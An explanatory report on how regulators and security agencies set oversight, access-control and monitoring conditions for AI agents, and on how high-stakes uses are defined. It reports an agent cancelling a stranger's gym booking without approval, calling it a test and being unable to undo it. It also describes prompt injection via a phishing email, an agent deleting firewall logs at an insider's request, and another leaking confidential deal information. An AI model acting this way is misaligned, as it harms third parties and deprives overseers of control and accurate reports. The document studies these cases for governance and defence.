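# Human oversight, access control and monitoring as conditions for using AI agents in high-stakes settings

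## What AI agents do, and who sets the conditions for using them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can itself send a payment, change a record or restart a server. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's intelligence and cyber security agency, and five partner agencies, says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Lawmakers, regulators, security agencies and AI model developers have responded by setting conditions that must be met before or during an agent's use. Three of them recur: a person must oversee the agent, its access to other systems must be limited, and someone must monitor what it does. The value of these conditions depends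 on exactly what they require and whether anyone can meet them in practice.

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), the same kind of model that runs a chatbot. The developer connects the model to software tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. A tool call is a single request by the agent to act on another system. The model chooses a first tool call based on the goal, then uses each result to choose the next, until it judges the task finished or a person stops it.

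### From instruction to effect

A gym booking in Australia shows the whole sequence on a small scale. In August 2026 the broadcaster ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works as a personal assistant through chat apps, to book his gym classes. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the passage of the report in which the agent told him, minutes later, that it had found a way to book several weeks ahead, much further than the gym meant to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

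The agent responded to that question with a tool call asking the gym's booking system to cancel the place of the person at the head of the waiting list. The system carried out the request without checking whether the agent had any right to make it. A stranger lost their place, and Andrew moved from fourth to third. The agent then described the cancellation to him as a test. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) reports that when he asked the agent to undo the change, it replied, "bad news — I can't add them back."

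The story rests largely on Andrew's account and the agent's messages to him. Engadget names Anthropic as the company behind the agent. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software answered Engadget's request for comment. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the report the next day, classing the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

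### Action-space and autonomy

How much harm an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy. Its action-space is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself what to do within that action-space. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, traces the two to different design choices in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Action-space depends on whether the agent works in a sealed-off test environment, on the organisation's own systems or on outside services, and on whether it can only read data or also change it. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on human involvement. An agent has less autonomy if it must follow a written procedure than if it can use its own judgement, and less if it must wait for approval than if a person audits its work afterwards.

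IMDA illustrates the point with four versions of a software-engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read any particular one; cannot change files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases features and fixes by itself |

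The agent at the bottom left can act freely but can do very little damage. The one at the top right could ruin a working product, and the main safeguard is the attention of the person who approves each step. An organisation that wants a safer agent can therefore take away some of its tools or some of its freedom to act. Removing a tool still limits the agent when staff are tired, whereas an approval step depends on how well the approver checks each action.

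Official texts do not always distinguish between what an agent has the power to do and whether it waits for a person. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* grades a meeting scheduler by "levels of autonomy". At level 1, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At level 2, it drafts an invitation for approval. At level 3, it schedules the meeting and notifies the user. At level 4, it watches for changes in people's availability and can reschedule within set limits. The move from level 1 to level 3 combines two changes that have separate remedies: the scheduler gains the power to send invitations, and it stops waiting for a person.

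In the gym case, Andrew's agent could cancel strangers' reservations because the booking system lacked a check, not because anyone had given the agent a tool for doing so. A list of the agent's intended permissions would not have included this action. The actions available to an agent therefore depend partly on how well other people have secured their systems, which its user may have no way of knowing.

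### Why rules for advisory systems fit agents badly

Rules for systems that only advise can rely on a pause in which a person reads the output and decides whether to act. The Government of Canada similarly distinguishes generative AI, which may describe what should be done, from agentic AI, which can attempt to do it. Without that pause, several assumptions behind these rules no longer hold.

An agent given one instruction may make dozens of tool calls, so a reviewer has more than a single output to check. Most of these calls seem too small to check, but an early error affects the later ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. A manager who saw only the final order might not notice anything wrong.

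IMDA warns that agents decide too quickly for oversight mechanisms to catch unauthorised actions reliably before they cause harm. People asked to keep pace can develop automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much, which grows as the system builds up a good record. They can also develop approval fatigue, paying less attention as requests for approval pile up. IMDA acknowledges in its summary that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". A rule that a person must review every output can work for a system that produces a few recommendations a day, but it becomes a bottleneck or a formality when the outputs are thousands of tool calls.

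Some agents also create sub-agents that each take on part of the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation. They describe a payment approval system in which one agent plans, one retrieves information and one executes. If a wrong payment goes out, it is hard to establish which component erred or who should answer for it, because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented. IMDA observes a related weakness in login systems, which are typically designed for one identifiable individual and so work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates other agents. The US standards institute NIST is also working on this problem.

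Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to divert an agent from its user's purpose by hiding instructions in material it reads. The six agencies give the example of an agent that monitors someone's email, reads a phishing message containing an attacker's instructions, and downloads malware. An agent diverted in this way acts with whatever permissions it holds, whereas a chatbot gives a misleading answer, which its reader has some chance of noticing.

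The agencies that have written most about agents do not think they need an entirely new body of rules. IMDA calls the underlying risks familiar, since an agent is still software built on a language model and inherits the weaknesses of both. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to deal with agents within their existing cyber security frameworks instead of setting up a separate discipline, though they admit that governance mechanisms designed for human actors do not always translate to agents. That seems about right. Access management, logging and incident response still apply, but organisations can no longer assume that a human decision comes between an output and its consequences. Each of the three conditions is partly an attempt to replace that assumption.

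### The three conditions

Human oversight means that a person with enough authority and information can approve, correct or stop what the agent does. Access control means technical limits on the systems, data and functions an agent can reach. These limits normally follow the rule of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Monitoring means recording and checking the agent's actions, during the work and afterwards, so that someone can notice a fault and respond.

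Human oversight, access control and monitoring were all weak or missing at the gym. The booking system let one customer's software cancel another customer's place. Andrew did not approve the cancellation and learned of it from the agent's own report, once it was too late.

"Human oversight" covers two different arrangements. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The difference would have been decisive for the person at the head of the waiting list. An approval step would have shown Andrew the cancellation before it happened, while someone watching would have seen it happen but had no way to reverse it. On-the-loop oversight protects people only when there is time to intervene or a way to undo the damage.

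Official bodies recommend different arrangements. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for the federal government's use of AI, gives a human on the loop as an example of suitable oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want human approval before any high-impact action. These positions are compatible because one agent can work under both arrangements. IMDA describes a middle setting in which the agent works alone but waits for a person before critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a fixed amount. A claim that an agent operates "under human oversight" is therefore uninformative unless it specifies which actions wait for a person.

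### What force the rules have

The same requirement, such as human approval for large payments, can appear in a law, a regulator's rulebook, an advisory leaflet, a technical standard or a contract. The consequences of ignoring it depend on where it appears, even when the wording is almost the same.

An AI statute binds the parties it names, usually the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Depending on the statute, a breach can lead to fines, an order to withdraw the system or a claim for damages. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which imposes oversight duties for high-risk systems. Older, more general laws also matter. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes that compliance with the Singapore framework is voluntary, but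 that organisations remain legally accountable for how their agents behave. A deployer in a country without an AI statute is still subject to the law on privacy, consumer protection and negligence.

Governments also set rules for their own use of AI. The Canadian guide tells public servants to check whether a planned use falls under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal rule that federal departments must follow. Breaching it has mainly administrative consequences, which stay within the government.

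Sector supervisors license or inspect firms in a particular industry, such as banking or medical devices. Their rules bind those firms directly but mostly affect technology suppliers indirectly, through the contract terms that the firms must obtain from their suppliers. A firm that breaks the rules may face an order to fix the problem, a fine, limits on its business or, at worst, the loss of its licence. Firms also have some reason to follow a supervisor's informal guidance, because the same supervisor will inspect them again.

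Advice from security agencies is not binding. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners end their guidance with a disclaimer that the material is general, that readers should not treat it as legal advice, and that the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. American agencies issued two more voluntary documents in October 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes one as the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. It urges developers to secure the closed environments in which they test models. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the other lists ten practices for handling incidents with rogue agents. Such advice can still gain force indirectly, because a customer may copy it into a contract, an insurer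 may ask about it, and a court may consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

Technical standards set out how to build, test or connect a system. They stay voluntary until a law refers to them, a buyer insists on them or a government adopts them for its own departments. A supplier that departs from one may fail an audit or lose a sale. The Digital Transformation Agency's material on agents extends an existing AI technical standard for Australian government agencies. Agencies "must" comply with the legislation and policies it refers to, while agentic systems "should" operate under human oversight.

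Developers' contract terms bind any customer who accepts them, in any industry and largely regardless of location. A developer that finds a breach can typically suspend the account or end the agreement without waiting for harm or for a regulator to act, which makes contract potentially the fastest of these instruments. But the contract is between the developer and the customer, so somebody in the position of the displaced gym-goer would normally have no right to enforce it. Contracts can also place obligations on suppliers. IMDA advises deployers to settle in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. Where a supplier cannot offer these, IMDA suggests looking for another product or narrowing what the agent does.

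Conditions differ in when they apply as well as in how binding they are. Before an agent is used, someone must have tested it, set its permissions and named the person responsible for it. Other duties continue for as long as the agent runs. Under the Canadian guide, for example, when the person accountable for an agent leaves the department, somebody must pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless another named person has taken over. An agent can therefore fall out of compliance because someone resigns, even if its software has not changed.

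A recommendation may concern either moment, but nobody can require an organisation to follow it. The guidance from the six agencies can confuse readers on this point because it is worded as if it set binding conditions, though it sets none. The agencies call rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", and they list least privilege in an appendix of things to have in place before implementing agents. A bank that disregards the guidance breaks no rule unless a statute, its supervisor or a contract requires the same thing.

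### The main texts written for agents

Six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) of the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April 2026 and CISA (2026) on 1 May. The agencies group the risks under privilege, design, behaviour, structure and accountability, and give recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Their most restrictive advice, in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' observation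 that agents already support mission-critical work, and with their later instructions on human approval for high-stakes actions. Perhaps the most natural reading is that they would prefer organisations to keep agents out of such work but are also writing for those that will not.

At least one edition of the text has changed a little since May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) dates from 21 July, and the centre modified the page on 10 September. It urges organisations to adopt agents "cautiously", while the Australian edition says "with security in mind". It also defines agents as relying on an LLM, while the Australian edition allows for other AI models. The restriction to low-risk tasks is identical in both. The Australian Signals Directorate has since added notices about particular events, including one on 24 July (Australian Signals Directorate,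 2026), after OpenAI models under test had accessed Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers. Its August notice on the gym booking extended the low-risk advice to individuals.

Singapore's framework came out on 22 January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, updated it again on 5 June, and expects to keep revising it. Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, should assess and limit the risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip users to act responsibly. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the May version added company case studies and new material on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias.

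IMDA is more permissive than the six agencies about which tasks agents should be given. It accepts that some tasks do not suit agents, but does not generally limit them to low-risk work. It says an organisation should weigh how likely a failure is and how bad it would be, apply its controls, and decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. One case study describes an agent that runs a company's monthly payroll, a process IMDA describes as high-stakes.

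The Canadian and Australian government guides are written for a narrower audience, each country's public servants. The Canadian guide adds two principles to the government's existing ones for generative AI. Bounded autonomy means tight and explicit limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions. Recoverability means that staff can pause or stop an agent and return its work to a safe state, with a full log that the agent cannot alter. According to the guide, agents in many government settings are best suited to tightly scoped internal work in which accountable public servants make the final decisions. The Australian addendum, from the Digital Transformation Agency, is closer to a checklist, with numbered statements and criteria that cover an AI system from design and testing to monitoring and shutdown.

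## What makes a use of an agent high-stakes

Rules for AI usually place the strictest conditions on the uses that could do the most harm, and rule-makers identify those uses in two ways. The European Union and the US federal government look mainly at the domain, so using AI in hiring or policing brings extra duties because of who could be hurt. Singapore's IMDA looks mainly at what the agent can change and whether the change can be reversed. The same agent can be high-stakes under one test but not the other.

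### Drawing the line by domain

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The first applies to products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. If one of those laws requires an independent body to assess a product, an AI system that is the product, or a safety component of it, is high-risk. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within those areas are high-risk. For example, software that scores an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that assesses only companies is not.

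Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission considers a system presented as useful for almost anything, such as a general assistant, to be high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

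The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, an answer from the European Commission's official help desk for the Act, explains why it still applies to them. The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A tool call is such an output. The bans on harmful manipulation therefore already cover agents, as do transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 for systems that deal with people or generate content. An agent with a high-risk purpose will also have to meet the high-risk requirements. The model inside the agent will typically be a general-purpose AI model, which the Act regulates separately.

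Under the Act, the Commission can consider autonomy and tool use when deciding whether an agent's underlying model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the model's developer. These factors do not affect whether a particular use falls under Annex III. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

Putting a person in charge of the agent does not change its class either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter what a system is for. The duty of oversight applies once a system is classed as high-risk. Human involvement affects classification only indirectly, through an exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that do not materially influence a decision. A provider can claim the exemption on its own assessment if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions,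 or prepares for an assessment without making one. Sorting visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" does not. A system that profiles people can never qualify.

Providers of agents will struggle to use this exemption. The Commission treats linked components as one system when together they influence a decision in a listed area, so a provider cannot qualify by splitting a recruitment agent into modules that each look procedural. One paragraph of the draft, read literally, denies the exemption to any component of an agentic system. Another still allows it for parts that are genuinely separable, and the final version will need to resolve the conflict.

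That final version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July, and a newsletter issue, EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*, gave the end of the year as the adoption date. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Lawmakers also changed the start date of the high-risk duties when they amended the Act in 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes in a timeline updated that October. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

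The American category, "high-impact" AI, applies only to the federal government's own use of AI. It comes from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on civil rights, access to jobs, housing or credit, access to critical government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the category merges two from the Biden administration, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI.

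In its memorandum, OMB presumes fifteen kinds of use to be high-impact, including traffic control, robots that could injure people, asylum risk assessments and federal hiring. An agency can decide that a use on the list does not meet the definition, but an official must document the decision and the agency must normally publish a summary. High-impact uses require testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum was still in force on 27 August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management issued guidance on applying it, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. It does not appear to have been replaced since.

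### Drawing the line by action

IMDA treats risk as a function of how bad a failure would be and how likely it is, and lists factors for each. Domain is one of several factors that affect severity, because some fields tolerate less error than others. A failure also does more harm if the agent can reach sensitive data, especially if it remembers that data between sessions. The harm is greater still if the agent can change records as well as read them, or has a broad tool such as control of a whole computer. Severity also depends on whether the agent's actions can be reversed. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email sent to an outsider. Some changes are easy to reverse in a database but create an obligation elsewhere, such as a contract or a sale.

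Failure becomes more likely as the agent gains autonomy, its task gets more complex, and more agents interact. An agent from an outside supplier is also harder to assess, because the deployer sees less of how it works. Access to outside systems appears on both of IMDA's lists, on one because the agent can leak data to those systems or overload them with requests, and on the other because they expose it to prompt injection.

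IMDA gives these factors no weights and sets no threshold, so two organisations could score the same agent differently. Each has to turn the list into rules of its own. Dayos, an automation company with headquarters in Singapore, did this for its internal IT help desk, where an agent now reads every request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before starting, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can anyone undo the action? Could a person realistically review each step? The scores put every type of ticket into one of three tiers, which IMDA published as a case study:

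| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket; no engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, faulty data mappings, failed connections between systems | Investigates and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it before anything runs |
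| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do this work |

Dayos made the switch in 45 days and says it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study shows that a company can sort its work this way, but it includes no error rates, so readers can't tell whether Dayos sorted its work correctly.

A test of reversibility has to cover the consequences of an action as well as the action itself. Tier 1 is the weak spot in Dayos's scheme because it treats a password reset as fully reversible. The reset can be undone, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, no later audit can take back what the impostor read in the meantime. The same is true of an access request granted to the wrong person.

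The tiers also rank actions as if severity and irreversibility always rose together. A trivial but permanent action has no obvious place in the table, and neither does a serious one that staff can quickly reverse. Dayos fixed the tiers in advance, but the agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is, so a ticket it misjudges could get less human review than Dayos intended.

### Cases where the two tests disagree

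A coding agent that can release changes straight to an online shop's live systems is outside the EU's high-risk class, because software engineering is not a listed use and the shop is not a regulated product. At an electricity company, Annex III covers such an agent only if its provider intends it as a safety component in running the supply. Yet the agent could delete the live code, which is one of IMDA's examples of disruption. It can change important systems in ways that may be hard to repair, and Dayos would not let its agent do this task. OMB's definition might cover the same agent at a federal agency, since it includes actions that significantly affect access to critical government services.

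The action test is more useful for this agent because the EU's legislators wrote Annex III to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A shop that loses its website suffers serious damage, but not of the kind the legislators were trying to prevent.

The domain test does better with a general assistant that ranks job applicants. The assistant reads CVs and returns a list, but it changes no records, and anyone can run it again. Apart from the personal data it handles, a quick look at its actions would suggest very little risk. But an applicant near the bottom of the list may never get an interview or find out why. IMDA mentions biased hiring decisions among the harms agents can cause, though an organisation scoring reversibility and write access could easily miss them.

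Annex III covers recruitment, and the draft guidelines leave a recruitment assistant little room for exemption. The European Commission considers ranking more than a narrow procedural task, and the specific evaluation of a case more than preparation. If the assistant uses personal data to predict how well someone would do the job, it is profiling that person and cannot be exempt.

It is less clear who would have the provider's duties. If an assistant's maker has clearly excluded hiring, an employer who changes the assistant's purpose to hiring can legally become the provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. It is unclear whether a manager who once pastes twenty CVs into a chat window has also changed the system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a user becomes a provider.

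The United States takes nearly the opposite position on the same tool. OPM told agencies in August that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, even though hiring is on OMB's list. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result has supplied the decision's justification, so the AI's output is no longer a "principal basis" for the decision. OPM adds that human oversight does not by itself exempt a tool. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can have a large effect on who gets hired without being subject to the safeguards.

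The objection is strong. OMB wrote that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. OPM also assumes that officials review the AI's work independently, yet the safeguards that no longer apply include the operator training, oversight and monitoring that would help an agency find out whether they do. The European position avoids this circularity, but it puts a carefully supervised tool in the same class as a badly supervised one.

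Neither approach works well when individually harmless steps combine to cause harm. Suppose a company lets an agent read customer records, write summaries and email suppliers. If the agent emails a supplier a summary of complaints that includes customers' names and addresses, the company has a data breach, even though none of those permissions would have raised concern on its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences that turn minor errors into major security problems.

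The European Commission would assess linked actions together only where they serve a high-risk purpose, so this leak would not count. A scheme that scores each type of ticket separately would also miss it. IMDA's approach is more helpful because it counts the complexity of the whole system as a risk factor and recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through all of an agent's workflows. The same map could show where confidential data might get out. To catch such chains of actions, an organisation has to assess what the agent's permissions allow in combination, which is much more work than scoring actions one at a time.

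Given these gaps, a deployer would do best to treat a use as high-stakes if it meets either test. A domain list protects people the deployer may not have thought about, such as rejected applicants. Scoring actions catches irreversible damage in fields that legislators have not listed. For example, the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking could not undo the cancellation, and fitness classes are unlikely ever to appear in Annex III. The drawback is that many more uses qualify, and each needs reviewers, restrictions and monitoring.

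### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six security agencies in all, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this advice would have no high-stakes agents to set conditions for. But the agencies also recommend that several agents approve any action with moderate stakes, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well.

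Part of the conflict disappears if "task" and "action" mean different things, since a low-risk task can contain a high-stakes action. The agencies describe an agent that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The patch was routine, but deleting the logs removed records that investigators might need. The agencies therefore want designers to prevent agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier activities on their own. On this reading, the rules for high-stakes actions are a backstop for agents that go beyond their approved tasks. This explains the advice on deleting records and resetting systems, but it cannot account for agents that support mission-critical defence work, where the task itself is high-stakes.

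The agencies may also mean the restriction to be temporary. In their conclusion they advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks, and to expect unexpected behaviour until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They also recommend increasing agents' access and autonomy in phases as operators gain experience. A temporary restriction is probably closer to what they intend, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "only" in the introduction, and readers could cite either passage to support the policy they prefer.

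The agencies do not define a low-risk task, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve. They tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, a method similar to Singapore's. Each organisation must therefore decide how much the restriction covers. IMDA gives more specific advice on OpenClaw, the software behind the gym incident. It tells organisations not to deploy the software as supplied in mission-critical environments, including any system that handles sensitive data or financial transactions. A manager can check a plan against that rule without first deciding what "low-risk" means.

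In American national security work, the restriction also competes with presidential pressure to move faster on AI. A presidential directive reported in June also calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The NSA, which wrote the guidance with five others, is itself a national security agency. OMB's high-impact rules exclude AI used in national security systems and leave it to separate defence and intelligence policies.

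## What laws and contracts require of the human overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. European data protection law limits the decisions a machine can make alone, so courts must decide how much a person has to contribute to a decision before it no longer counts as automated. AI developers add conditions in the terms their customers accept. Few of these texts explicitly require a person to approve an agent's actions, and lawyers disagree about whether the most important one implies it.

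### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text as amended to 27 July 2026). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

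Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column below applies each ability to an imaginary recruitment agent that ranks applicants, books interviews and sends rejections.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | For a recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it misreads some CV layouts, and notice if it starts rejecting everyone from one region |
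| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a ranking can be wrong after months of looking right |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score measures fitness for the job or similarity to past recruits |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist, or fill a post without the agent |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stop a batch of rejections halfway and still know which ones went out |

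The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue that a particular system needs less. Item (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness doesn't guarantee that they resist it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the penalties that courts will enforce when oversight has to remain effective, describes a failure of this kind as one the provision "anticipates and cannot prevent".

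Item (d) is harder to apply to agents than to systems that only advise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which a startup's agent disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition to an outside party, then sent an unapproved apology. An overseer with a working override could have prevented the apology but could not have undone the disclosure. The agent was probably not high-risk under the Act, but a high-risk agent would pose the same difficulty. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies item (e) as the only provision in the Act that requires providers to build in a way to halt the system.

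Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These exceptions cover police and border authorities, who are among the most obvious users of the technology.

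### What the deployer must do

A provider's stop button is useful only if the deployer gives someone the job of pressing it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They may otherwise organise their staff as they choose.

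The Act does not define competence, authority or support. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that compliance teams often point to an existing organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show who has authority over a system, but not whether that person can interpret a score or has time to do so.

Both articles place duties on companies and none on the individual overseer, but in practice the individual may still get the blame. *The Law of Stop* argues that thinking in terms of oversight pushes liability onto frontline staff who lack real control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a legal analysis of Article 14 in which Fink warns that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" for failures that no person in that position could realistically prevent. The word "support" in Article 26 offers some protection, since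 an employer who gives a reviewer an impossible job has arguably not supported them.

### When the duties begin

Neither article applies yet. Both take effect with the other high-risk duties, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Annex III date was 2 August 2026 until an amending law postponed it. The National Law Review identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The European Commission's consolidated text marks new and amended passages, and none are in Article 14, so the wording of the oversight duty has not changed.

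*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027 the question of whether the human fallback is real "is settled, if at all, by contract". This slightly overstates the case, because data protection law already limits automated decisions about individuals, and supervisors in fields such as banking have their own rules. But it is close to the truth for an agent that makes no decisions about individuals and works in an industry without such rules.

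### Approving each action, or being able to intervene

Suppose the recruitment agent sends 50 rejections an hour while a trained staff member watches a dashboard and can stop it at any moment. Whether this satisfies Article 14 depends on whether the article requires someone to approve each action or only to be able to intervene.

Most of the wording favours a power to intervene over a duty to approve every action. An overseer who can "override or reverse" an output, or interrupt a system, is dealing with something that runs by itself. Paragraph 5 supports this reading. For biometric identification, it requires oversight measures to ensure, "in addition", that nobody acts before two people have confirmed the match. If the rest of the article already made every action wait for a person, the legislators would only have needed to require a second person. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced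 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, refers to helping people decide "if, when and how to intervene", which implies that sometimes they will not intervene.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. It is doubtful that no one needs to be present, because overseers must also be able to "duly monitor" the system, which is hard to do without being there at least some of the time.

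Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reach a similar result by analysing cause and effect. They compare a person in the loop to a gate, which has to open before the process can continue, and a person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that is already running. A thirty-second window to veto an action is a switch, because the action goes ahead if nobody responds. Baum and Laux place human oversight on the loop, and also require that the person be prepared and able to reduce risk substantially. On this account, somebody who clicks "approve" on every decision without thinking is in the loop but is not overseeing. They say they are proposing a general vocabulary, not interpreting the Act's terms, so their work supports this reading of Article 14 but does not settle it.

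In a non-binding guideline on Article 14, Spain's AI supervision agency describes having a person validate each action as the level of oversight "usually recommended" for high-risk uses, even when the volume is high (AESIA, 2025). The agency does not particularly recommend human-on-the-loop oversight for such uses, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. In one of its examples, an automated system proposes an amount of social aid for a family, and a public official must validate it. In another, a smart insulin pump proposes a dose, and a doctor must validate or adjust it before the patient receives it.

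The guideline is less strict than this makes it sound. AESIA concedes that intervening in every action is often impossible at high volumes. It also defines on-the-loop oversight as review after an action has taken place, so it is comparing prior approval with later correction. This leaves out the supervisor who watches in real time and can stop an action before it takes effect. In the insulin example, a doctor can approve each dose only because the system proposes doses slowly enough. Automated pumps now in use adjust delivery every few minutes, which is too often for a doctor to approve each adjustment.

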